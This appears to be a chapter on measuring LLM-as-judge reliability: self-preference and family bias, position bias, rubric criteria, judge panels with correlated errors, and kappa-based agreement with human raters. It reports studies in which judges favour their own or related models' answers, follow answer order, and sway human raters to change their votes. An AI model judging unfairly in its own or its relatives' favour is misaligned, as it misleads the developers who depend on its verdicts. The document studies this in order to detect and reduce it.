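Correlations were less consistent for summaries, ranging from 0.04 to 0.83 depending on the model and the prompt. For most translation pairs, correlations were below 0.6. Czech to Ukrainian reached 0.95, partly because one of the measures discards Cyrillic letters, so both methods easily identified it as bad. None of the tasks involved dialogue, and the measures being tested were older formulas and small trained programs, not model judges.

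The procedure still needs people to supply the correct answers it starts from and to decide which errors count as damage. For a ferry bot, a wrong departure time is serious, but a missing greeting is not. A general-purpose model may not know that a wrong deck number is harmless on one ship but sends passengers to a locked door on another.

The greatest difficulty is knowing whether the procedure works for a new task. On one English question-answering dataset, the correlation was 0.87 when Qwen 3 damaged the answers and 0.21 when Llama 4 Scout did, with the same kind of prompt. Without the human ratings, nobody could have told which model's damaged answers to trust, so a new task may still need a small pilot with human raters.

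## Do judges favour their relatives or recognise better answers?

Suppose the ferry company's student is a small Qwen model, and a larger Qwen model judges it against the current bot. The student wins 62% of the comparisons. The judge may be favouring a relative, but the student may also give better answers, in which case a fair judge would choose it just as often.

A judge shows *self-preference* when it favours its own outputs more than their quality justifies, and *family preference* when it does the same for outputs of other models from its developer or series. Unlike preference leakage, neither requires the judge or a relative to have trained the candidate. To measure either, researchers need to know how much support the same outputs would have received without the relationship.

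### Keeping the candidate and changing the judge

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used a crossed design, in which every judge marks every candidate, to study four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied one model as a candidate and a different one as a judge, so each judge marked a relative's text but never its own. The candidates answered 194 prompts from existing chat benchmarks. Four candidates make six pairs, and each of the four judges saw every pair in both orders, which gives 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments.

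A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A judge's support for a candidate is the candidate's average score over all its comparisons. The two scores in each comparison add up to 1, so a judge's support for the four candidates always averages 50%.

Comparing candidates' scores within one judge does not separate bias from differences in candidate quality. The Qwen judge gave the Qwen candidate 62.0% and the other three an average of 46.0%, a gap of 16 points. The Yi judge gave the Yi candidate 49.7% and the others an average of 50.1%. These results make the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair, but Qwen was also the strongest candidate and Yi the weakest, including by the other judges' scores.

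| Candidate | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Gap between judges | Gap within its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

Small mismatches are due to rounding. The fourth column compares different judges on the same candidate. By this measure, the Yi and Qwen judges favour their relatives equally.

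The algebra shows why the two measures differ. Write judge j's support for candidate c as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c),

where b(c) is the candidate's general strength and g(j, c) is whatever this judge adds for this candidate. For a judge and candidate from the same family f, the gap within the judge works out as (4/3) × [b(f) + g(f, f)], so a strong candidate makes its relative look biased. The gap between judges is (4/3) × g(f, f), and the candidate's strength has dropped out. In the data, the first measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the candidates' strength and the second had one of −0.24. Four families are very few for a correlation, but the algebra predicts the same problem for any number.

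The average lift was 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. This slightly overstates what one related judge adds, because the comparison judges also had relatives to favour. If every judge adds 5 points to its relative's support and takes about 1.7 from each rival, a model gets 6.7 points more support from its related judge than from the others. For the ferry company, with one related judge, the better guess is therefore 5 points, enough to raise a win rate from 57% to 62%.

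The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Awuni and colleagues repeated the analysis in 72 ways, for instance with different rules for ties or smaller judges. The lift was always positive but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Leaving out the Qwen judge reduced the main estimate to 3.7 points.

### Better answers, familiar text and first place

The crossed design controls for differences in quality that all the judges detect, but not for those that only a related judge detects. If Gemma's answers had a real strength that the other three judges missed, the Gemma judge's higher scores would be correct but would still look like bias.

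Awuni and colleagues had three language researchers compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They discarded the verdicts of one researcher, who failed quality criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs. If the model judges favoured relatives only because the relatives' answers were better, the family effect should shrink once the analysis accounts for the human verdicts. It did not shrink in a regression on 248 of these pairs, where the coefficient for a shared family was 0.370 without the human verdicts and 0.382 with them.

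This makes a hidden difference in quality less likely, but the two people agreed on only two thirds of the pairs, so their verdicts are a rough measure of quality. The model judges weren't very accurate either. They matched the agreed human verdict 57% of the time, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched it 42% of the time.

A judge may favour its relatives' answers because it prefers predictable text, which is text it would be likely to write itself. It could do this without recognising which model wrote the answer. The typical token in a relative's answer had a probability of about 0.50 for the judge, compared with 0.25 in an unrelated model's answer. When the researchers added this difference to their regression, the coefficient for a shared family fell from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%.

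These results don't establish that predictability causes 61% of the preference. Clear, conventional prose may be both easier to predict and better, and adding a variable to this kind of regression can change the coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. To test for causation, researchers would need to vary how predictable the answers are while keeping their quality the same, which none of the studies discussed here has done. Still, the explanation fits the preference leakage experiments, where judges favoured their student models' answers without being able to recognise them.

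The judges also changed their choice in 55.4% of pairs, on average, when the two answers swapped places. The rate was 42.1% for Qwen, 47.3% for Llama, 53.4% for Yi and 78.8% for Gemma.

Random inconsistency alone can't produce a figure as high as Gemma's 78.8%. Suppose a judge picks one of the answers with probability p each time, whatever the order. Its two verdicts then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. If the judge instead ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability q, the verdicts disagree with probability q² + (1 − q)². On this model, a rate of 78.8% would mean that Gemma chose the first answer about 88% of the time.

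Showing each pair in both orders cancels this bias, because a reversed verdict counts as a tie, but the tie also hides any family preference on that pair. Among pairs where the judge chose the same answer in both orders, the average lift was 21.1 points. This isn't a better estimate than 6.7, because these pairs are not representative and Qwen contributed far more of them than Gemma. But it means that a modest measured preference can come from a judge that was mostly following the order.

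### Judges that mark their own answers

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people as the standard of quality from the start. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then scored all the answers, including their own. Three trained annotators scored every answer too. In simplified form, the researchers fitted this equation for each judge:

judge's score = a + b × human score + s × own + f × family.

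Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a relative wrote it. The term a allows for a lenient judge, and b for one that responds less to quality than people do. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, a judge with a = 0, b = 0.8 and s = 0.25 gives 0.40 to the one by an unrelated model and 0.65 to its own.

Self-preference varied by judge: it was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and close to zero for two older Claude models. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured their relatives, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama also had the smallest lift in the crossed study, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

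The biases were tiny, around 0.02 on a scale where most models' averages lay between 0.90 and 1, but the gaps between strong models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were also tiny. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the method. If a judge likes a style that people don't care about, and also writes in it, its measured self-preference will include the effect of that style. They checked answer length, the most obvious candidate, and it changed the results very little.

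Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested much newer models on 620 questions from practising physicians. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question and then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. The main measure again keeps the answer and changes the judge:

answer rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model's own judge.

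First place is rank 1, so a positive difference means that the judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. The difference averaged 1.22 places and was positive for all eight judges. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest difference, 2.94. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

A simple win rate is a misleading measure of how much a judge favours its own answers, because it also depends on how good those answers are. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals', but the other judges also put its answers near the top. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of comparisons, yet it ranked its answers 0.32 places higher than the other judges did.

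The rank measure can understate a judge's bias towards its own answers when other judges already rank them near the top. The other judges placed Opus's answers at about 2.0 on average, so Opus could have moved them up by at most about one place, and its figure of 0.97 is close to that maximum. Comparing this figure with Sol's 2.94 could make Opus look much less biased than it is.

Raw scores are also misleading because a judge that marks every model harshly can still rank its own answers first. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher.

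When Ansari and colleagues then showed the judges the models' names on 200 of the questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Hiding the names therefore does little to reduce this bias, and the judges must be responding to something in the answers.

The bias also appeared in conversation. When the same models played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, the average bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, whether the judges saw two, four, six or eight turns. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for single questions because the tasks differed in more than length.

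Nobody yet knows which judges were right, because the physicians' review was incomplete when the researchers published. Without that review, a judge that applied unusual but sound medical standards to both its grading and its own answers would look just as biased as one that merely favoured its own style.

### Earned and unearned preference

Tasks with right answers can settle whether judges favour their own answers or recognise better ones. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The study focused on cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct, and called a judge's choice of its own answer legitimate if that answer was correct and harmful if it wasn't.

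Models that solved more problems were generally better judges. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 in programming. The strongest judges also chose their own answers more often, and they were usually right to do so. In mathematics, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution, it was right 96.6% of the time.

But when its own solution was wrong and the other was right, the same model still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. If a model's answer is the correct one in 96 of 100 comparisons where only one answer is right, it could pick its own every time, without reading either, and be right 96% of the time. A high share of legitimate preference is therefore rather poor evidence that a model judges answers well, although it is good evidence that the model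 solves problems well.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most of the 86% probably comes from the difficulty of the problems rather than from judges favouring their own answers. A model usually gets a problem wrong because the problem is hard for it, and it may judge answers to hard problems badly whoever wrote them. To control for this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model and measured how much less the judge favoured it.

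Qwen2.5-7B showed no self-preference in a reading test. It gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 30.0% of being the better one, compared with 36.5% for other models' wrong answers. Gemma-2-9B clearly favoured its own answers on open-ended prompts where other models had decided which answer was worse. It gave its own worse answers an average probability of 43.5%, compared with 20.6% for other models' worse answers.

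Across their repetitions of four earlier studies, such uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and half the results lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference was not negligible. Among the Qwen2.5 judges on the open-ended prompts, it grew with model size, from 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 11.9 at 32 billion.

The control also weakens the case for reasoning as a remedy for self-preference. Chen and colleagues had found that judges made fewer harmful choices when they reasoned before giving a verdict. But once Roytburg and colleagues subtracted ordinary mistakes, they found only limited evidence that reasoning reduces self-preference. Reasoning may instead make the judge better at the task, which would still be useful.

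Why a judge gives its relatives higher scores matters less to a developer than to a researcher. If a judge accepts the false claim that dogs travel free on the ferry, it will give higher scores to any chatbot that repeats it, related or not. By the stricter definition, this isn't self-preference. But a judge's relatives are more likely than other models to make the same errors, so they would still benefit.

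### Marking against specific criteria

The best evidence that a judge can be fair to its relatives comes from *Hy-MultiTurn*, a test of long conversations. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) wrote 209 Chinese dialogues of 12 to 76 turns. In one, the user mentions early on that there is cat hair on the couch and, dozens of turns later, asks for flowers that are easy to grow. A bot that suggests lilies, which poison cats, fails. The researchers split each task into criteria that a reply either meets or misses, 6,317 in all, and fixed these before adding distracting turns to the conversation.

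A program checked one of the six kinds of task. GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro judged the other five, one item at a time. After adjusting for each judge's leniency and each candidate's ability, the researchers found that judges scored candidates from their own model family 0.4 points higher out of 100. Chance could easily explain this difference (p = 0.24). The three judges ranked the 22 tested configurations in nearly the same order, and all of them put GPT-5.5 first.

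This is a good result from recent models, on a task closer to the ferry company's than most. But only six of the 22 configurations had a relative among the judges, so it doesn't rule out bias. The 0.4 points also can't be compared directly with the 6.7 points in the crossed study, because the same bias looks larger as a win rate. When a judge has to name a winner, a bonus that is small in an absolute score can decide many close contests.

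The natural explanation is that specific criteria leave a judge less room for taste, but the evidence is mixed. When Ansari and colleagues removed their judges' marking criteria on 100 questions, the bias hardly changed, at 1.26 places. This is weak evidence about specific criteria, because the ones removed were broad, such as accuracy, clinical utility and completeness, and the judges were free to rank the answers differently from their scores.

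Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on precise criteria. Twelve judges gave a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and on two benchmarks a program could check every verdict. For criteria that an answer had failed, the researchers compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. The ratio of these two rates is 1 when a judge shows no self-preference.

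Eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1 on instructions such as "no commas", but only two of these results were clearly more than chance. Most judges had a clear bias when judging whether a program would pass a given test, and GPT-5's ratio was 20. But GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts, so its ratio compares two rare kinds of mistake. The errors of a model that makes few may also be the hardest to spot. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, because the ratio stayed above 7 in three of four groups of similar difficulty.

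On HealthBench, GPT-5 favoured its own answers by about 4 points out of 100 compared with how it marked other models. The smallest Gemma model favoured its own by nearly 11 points, while the larger Llama judge showed no such preference. These figures are less reliable than those a program checked, because the standard was the majority verdict of five model judges. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication or when to send a patient to emergency care than on whether the answer had followed instructions.

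Pombal and colleagues also gave some of the judges the same criteria in several formats. Self-preference was clearly worse when a judge chose between two answers than when it marked one at a time.

These results fit together if what matters is whether a judge can settle an item by reading the reply. Anyone can see a comma or a lily, but working out what a program will do is harder, and whether a reply "communicates well" is partly a matter of taste. This is a conjecture, because no study here has varied the precision of the criteria while keeping the replies and judges the same. It suggests a simple precaution for the ferry company, which can ask the judge whether a reply states that check-in closes at 17:30 and score the broader question of which reply is more helpful separately.

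### Panels of judges from several developers

Another common precaution is to average several judges' scores. If one judge in a panel of four gives the student 5 extra points and the other three are neutral, the panel's average rises by only 1.25. On tasks with instructions such as "no commas", Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

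A stricter rule is that no judge may score its own family. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) applies this rule in a system where models write a test, answer it and mark one another's answers, without human labels. The paper also tested judging without the rule, with GPT-4o-mini as both a candidate and a judge on three model-written tests. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 0.04 in clinical reasoning and disfavoured them by 0.04 in both law and drug interactions. Removing judges from the candidate's own family changed no ranking and moved no score by more than 0.016.

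Apartsin and Aperstein take this as evidence that a mixed panel is already robust. The result is encouraging, but each test had only 40 questions. In clinical reasoning, the two best candidates were 0.009 apart, so even a small bias could have changed the winner.

Excluding judges from scoring their relatives can make a comparison unfair, because the candidates no longer face the same panel. If one judge gives everybody high marks, its relatives lose a high mark that their rivals keep, and their average scores suffer. The judges in the dental hygiene project differed enough in strictness for this to matter. A developer can avoid the problem by using only judges unrelated to any candidate, or by first correcting for each judge's average strictness.

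The ferry company also has to decide which models count as a judge's relatives. If its student is a Qwen model trained on Claude's text, and its current bot runs on a GPT model, a judge from any of the three developers could favour one of the two bots. CoEval's rule considers only the candidate's own developer, so it would allow Claude as a judge.

Adding judges can make a panel worse. Apartsin and Aperstein measured how consistently a panel scored answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two well-matched judges reached 0.70, and adding two weaker ones lowered the figure to 0.45 and then 0.40. They propose giving more weight to judges that agree with the rest. This worked against three deliberately broken judges, which received almost no weight, and against six that gave random scores, because those scores didn't agree with any other judge's. But when five judges with the same systematic error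 were combined with four competent ones, the five formed the consensus and the resulting ranking was reversed.

How much do real judges err together? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items from each of three existing datasets. Two of these ask whether one sentence follows from another, and the third asks which of two explanations is more plausible. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of them. The number of effectively independent votes in a panel is

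n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r],

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. If the judges err independently, r is 0 and nine judges are worth nine votes. If they always err together, r is 1 and nine are worth one. On the first dataset r was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. However many judges of this kind one adds, the total can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

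All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time. Established methods of weighting the votes, including some that used the correct answers, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent judges.

Kohli's items may make the panel look somewhat worse than it would on other items. They come from a collection built to study disagreement among people, and two thirds of each sample had medium or high disagreement, so some verdicts counted as wrong may be defensible. The estimate was much the same, 2.0 votes, when the task was to choose the better of two chatbot replies, so difficult items are unlikely to fully explain the result.

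A panel of judges unrelated to the model being judged can therefore cancel a preference that only one family has, but not a mistake that most models make. On the first dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and an average of 67.5% across the nine judges. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A developer who doesn't know which judge is best gains something from using a panel, and finding out takes human labels.

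## Agreement between model judges and human raters

The usual way to check a model judge is to have people rate some of the same replies and count how often the judge agrees with them. A high agreement rate is easy to misread, because it can come from an easy test, a judge that approves nearly everything, or leaving out the cases on which the judge was unsure.

### From raw agreement to kappa

Suppose the ferry company's judge and a human rater mark the same 100 replies according to whether they solve the passenger's problem.

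| | Rater: solved | Rater: not solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: solved | 76 | 9 | 85 |
| Judge: not solved | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 76 + 11 = 87 replies, so the *raw agreement* is 87%. But a judge that approved every reply without reading it would agree with the rater 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if judge and rater gave their verdicts independently, each approving as often as they do now. Here both would approve 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of replies by chance and both would reject 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%, so p_e is 0.71 and κ is 0.16/0.29, or about 0.55. The judge that approves everything gets a kappa of 0.

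Kappa doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. This judge approves 9 of the 20 replies that the rater rejected, and rejects 4 of the 80 that the rater approved. For the ferry company, the nine bad replies it approved are the bigger problem.

For marks on a scale, such as 1 to 3, researchers often use a *quadratically weighted* kappa, in which a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

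A chance-corrected agreement score can also be low when people hardly disagree. The annotators for *MEDAL* rated, from 1 to 5, how human the simulated users sounded in 600 conversations. Even by the stricter annotator's score, 98% of the conversations got a 4 or a 5, yet Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was 0.26. When nearly all the ratings are high, there is little variation for raters to agree about. It is therefore best to publish the full table of verdicts along with kappa.

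### Ranking replies and ranking systems

Agreement on single replies matters most when a developer uses the judge to find bad ones. A developer choosing between chatbots needs to know whether the judge ranks them in the same order as people do. Researchers can measure either kind of agreement with a rank correlation. They can compare the judge's ranking of individual replies with the raters' ranking, or they can average each system's scores from the judge and from the raters, then compare the two rankings of systems.

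A judge can agree well with people on individual replies but rank systems wrongly, or the reverse. Suppose people give system A's replies an average of 3.0 out of 5 and system B's an average of 3.4. One judge is often a point off, but too high as often as too low. Its scores will correlate poorly with human ratings across replies, but its averages over a few hundred replies will be close to 3.0 and 3.4. Another judge orders the replies within each system exactly as people do, but adds half a point to each of A's. Its correlation across replies may look excellent, but it ranks A above B, while people rated B higher.

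Human raters disagree, so no model judge can agree with all of them. Researchers therefore usually compare the judge's rate of agreement with humans to the human-to-human rate, which is how often two different raters give the same verdict.

### Where the figure of 80% comes from

The often-cited claim that model judges agree with people more than 80% of the time comes from the 2023 MT-Bench study. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include roleplay and maths. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna, Alpaca and LLaMA answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged the pairs in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its verdict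 changed.

These are the results for the first question of each pair. Those for the follow-ups are nearly the same.

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Votes without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |

The well-known figure comes from the second row, which excludes every comparison in which the person or GPT-4 declared a tie or GPT-4 gave inconsistent verdicts. These exclusions remove more than a third of the votes.

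Leaving out ties can make an inconsistent judge look better than it is. Zheng and colleagues compared three judges with about 3,000 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. When ties were left out, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 87% of the time, Claude-v1 84% and GPT-3.5 83%, so the three look about equally good. With all votes included, the figures are 64%, 53% and 54%. Claude's 84% covers fewer than half of the votes. In a separate test with pairs of very similar answers, Claude gave the same verdict after the order of the answers was swapped only 24% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4.

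Agreement also depends on how much the compared models differ in quality. GPT-4's agreement with people, again excluding ties, rose from about 70% for pairs of models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. Unequal pairs, such as GPT-4 and plain LLaMA, are easy to judge and raise the average. If the ferry company's student and current bot are close in quality, agreement should be closer to 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

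GPT-4 agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other, 85% against 81%, but a judge can beat the human-to-human rate just by siding with the majority. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, while a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people. GPT-4's higher rate therefore doesn't show that it judged better than people. On a stricter test, a single person agreed with the majority 90% of the time, compared with 85% for GPT-4. The 90% is probably slightly too high, since each person's own vote helped to form the majority.

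All of these judges are long obsolete, so their results are now only of historical interest. The study's design is still a common template, and some researchers still use its human-to-human agreement rates as a standard for quite different tasks.

### Judges that read whole conversations

An MT-Bench conversation has two turns. In *Dialogue-SWEBench*, King and Flanigan (2026) had Gemma 4 31B judge much longer conversations, in which coding assistants had to ask questions to find out what a user wanted. They combined four language models with three assistant designs to make 12 systems. Human annotators rated 30 conversations from each system, 360 in all, for *naturalness* and *coherence* on scales from 1 to 3. Naturalness was how easy the assistant was to understand and talk to. Coherence was whether each turn followed from the previous ones and whether the turns together led towards a solution.

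The weighted kappa was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. King and Flanigan also compared how the judge and the annotators ranked the twelve systems. Of the 66 possible pairs, they kept those whose human ratings differed by more than chance would easily explain. The judge and the annotators ranked the same system higher in all 42 of these pairs for naturalness and in 43 of 51 (84.3%) for coherence. The judge was only moderately good on single conversations but ordered the systems fairly well, as one would expect if many of its errors cancel out.

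These percentages leave out the close pairs, 24 on naturalness and 15 on coherence, which are often the ones a developer has to decide between. The judge also rated GPT-5-mini with the researchers' own design level with or below other systems on coherence, although the annotators found it the most coherent of the 12, so a developer who relied on the judge would have passed it over.

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested assistants that use software tools, such as a basketball results service, to answer three successive requests from a simulated user. OpenAI's gpt-oss judged whether the assistant had fully met each request and scored every conversation on consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability. Agreement between its judgments and human annotations was 0.68 (kappa) for whether the assistant met the request and 0.53 (weighted kappa) for the five aspects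 of quality.

The table shows the results of both studies. Its first row comes from a side task in which GPT-5-mini sorted the coding assistants' messages.

| What the model had to decide | Study | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does this message ask the user for information? | King and Flanigan | 0.87 |
| How natural is the assistant? | King and Flanigan | 0.70 |
| Did the assistant meet the request? | Gholami and colleagues | 0.68 |
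| How good is the conversation on five aspects? | Gholami and colleagues | 0.53 |
| How coherent is the conversation? | King and Flanigan | 0.51 |

Kappas from different tasks are not strictly comparable, because they depend on the rating scale and on how common each verdict is. The order is still plausible, since a reader can answer the first question from one message, while the last requires judging a whole conversation, which people also find hard.

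A study by Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) offers a different kind of evidence in favour of model judges. It compared human-written replies with a language model's replies in role-play conversations for professional training. The 38 participants preferred the human-written replies, and their ratings of these replies rose over the course of a conversation while their ratings of the model's replies fell. The model judge's evaluations also favoured the human-written replies and showed the same widening gap.

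This agreement is a good sign. A judge that favored text that sounds model-written would have preferred the model's replies, so a bias shared by models cannot explain the agreement. A judge that gave every human-written reply a fixed bonus would have reproduced the preference for those replies but not its change from turn to turn. The result is weaker evidence about comparisons of two chatbots, whose replies usually differ less from each other than a model's replies differ from a person's.

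### Judging emotional support

Model judges did less well on a task where the experts often disagreed. *MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) describes a system that answers people who write about their distress on Reddit and takes their earlier posts into account. Five raters with graduate training in psychology scored and ranked four replies to each of 100 posts, one from MindTailor and one from each of three rival methods. Three model judges chose between MindTailor's reply and each rival's.

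Leaving out ties, any two of the judges agreed with each other 82% to 91% of the time, over a larger set of replies. The judges agreed with the experts 70% to 77% of the time when the researchers worked out the experts' preferences from their scores, and 58% to 69% of the time when they used the experts' own rankings. The higher agreement among the judges fits Mukherjee and colleagues' worry about shared blind spots.

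Han and colleagues set these figures beside the human-to-human rates from MT-Bench, 63% with ties and 81% without. But those rates come from graduate students who compared answers about travel, maths and coding. The experts' own agreement would be a better yardstick. Han and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.645, a measure of how far scores reflect differences between replies instead of differences between raters. This is the reliability of the average of five experts. For a single expert, the standard conversion gives

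0.645 / (5 − 4 × 0.645) ≈ 0.27,

so one expert's score is a rather poor guide to another's. Even the 0.645 came only after a second round. The researchers had found low agreement in the first, made the criteria more precise, and asked raters whose scores were far from the median to mark those replies again.

The judges also look weaker when compared with a simple baseline. The experts gave MindTailor an average rank of 2.12 among the four methods, which means they preferred it to the other methods in (4 − 2.12)/3, or about 63%, of the pairings. A judge that always chose MindTailor would therefore agree with the experts about 63% of the time. The three model judges agreed with them 58%, 66% and 69% of the time.

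The judges picked the same winner as the experts, MindTailor, but they also exaggerated its lead. The experts ranked it almost level with a method called MentalAgora, at 2.12 and 2.14, although they gave MindTailor better average scores. The judges preferred MindTailor in 75% to 85% of comparisons between the two. In a separate study, 50 people rated replies to their own posts. They also ranked MindTailor first, but they put MentalAgora third, while the experts put it second. A judge that agrees perfectly with one group of people may therefore still disagree with another.

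### A harder set of conversations

In *MEDAL*, ten annotators with a background in linguistics looked for eight faults in 600 model-written conversations, 100 each in Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. The faults included self-contradiction, repetition, false statements and a lack of empathy. The researchers then tested whether models could find the same faults. Models that reason before they answer did better than those that don't, but even the best judges could not reliably detect when a chatbot lacked empathy or common sense or said something irrelevant.

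The choice of conversations partly explains why other results are more favorable. The researchers picked a balanced mix of faulty and sound conversations, and left out those in which the chatbot lapsed into another language, because a simple program can catch these. In an ordinary sample, most faults are rare. By GPT-4.1's count, the best chatbot gave false information in 2.7% of its conversations, so a judge that never reported false information would be right about this chatbot 97% of the time.

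GPT-4.1 labeled the conversations first, however, and the researchers used its labels to select the 600. Faults that GPT-4.1 misses may therefore be scarce in the benchmark, which would inflate the scores of judges that miss the same faults. German and Spanish had only one annotator each, so the benchmark has no rate of agreement between humans for those languages. All six languages have far more training text than the ferry company's Estonian.

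### A pleasant conversation and an unsolved problem

A judge can agree well with people on a question that matters less than others. In ToolTurns, ranking the nine assistants by quality marks gave a very different order from ranking them by the share of requests they met, with a rank correlation of 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest quality marks but met only 56.3% of requests, the second-lowest share. Claude Opus 4.8 met the most, at 69.6%.

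In one conversation, a user asked about the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the phone database returned a list of brands that broke off at Lenovo. GPT-5.4-mini reported the problem and gave up, then did the same for both follow-up requests. It got 0.925 out of 1 for quality because nothing it wrote contradicted the database. Claude Opus 4.8 warned the user that the database was unreliable and described the phone from general knowledge. The judge accepted all three of its answers but gave the conversation only 0.60 for quality. Gholami and colleagues present this as a difference between the two measures and don't say which assistant behaved better.

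The exact correlation means little with only nine assistants. Based on the published scores, it would be 0.64 without GPT-5.4-mini. The measure of success also comes from the same judge. In the coding study, however, programs test whether the assistant has fixed the code, so measuring success requires no judge, and King and Flanigan found no clear relationship between naturalness and success there either.

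A judge and a human rater can also agree on a wrong verdict if both rely on the same faulty information. In another ToolTurns conversation, the user asked what time an 11:00 US Central meeting would be in Pacific time. The conversion tool ignored daylight saving time and returned 8:00. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 9:00, but the judge, which had instructions to check answers against the tool's output, marked it wrong. A human rater with the same instructions and no other information might well have done the same.

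### Errors that fall on one system

An average can hide errors that all favour one candidate. Suppose the ferry company has people and a model judge assess 100 replies from the student and 100 from the current bot.

| | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 70 | 84 | 15 | 1 |
| Current bot | 75 | 73 | 6 | 8 |

The judge makes 30 errors in 200 verdicts, so it agrees with people 85% of the time, and kappa is about 0.60. Both figures are as good as many in the studies above. The judge is about equally accurate on the two systems, with 84% agreement on the student and 86% on the current bot. But its errors on the current bot nearly cancel out, while almost all its errors on the student favour the student, so it picks the wrong winner. A judge related to the student or its teacher could easily produce this pattern.

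A single kappa for a whole study can't rule out favouritism. In ToolTurns, gpt-oss was both the judge and one of the nine assistants. By its own verdicts, it met the fewest requests, which makes gross favouritism unlikely. But only a separate comparison with human verdicts could show whether its verdicts on its own conversations were too favourable.

### Raters with the same weaknesses as the judge

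Agreement with human raters is evidence of a model judge's accuracy only to the extent that the raters are right. The crowd workers who rated models trained to imitate ChatGPT seem to have missed factual errors in confidently written answers, and GPT-4's ratings showed the same pattern.

The MT-Bench study hints at how persuasive a model judge can be. When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the person GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The study can't show whether they had overlooked something or GPT-4 had argued well for a verdict that was no better than theirs.

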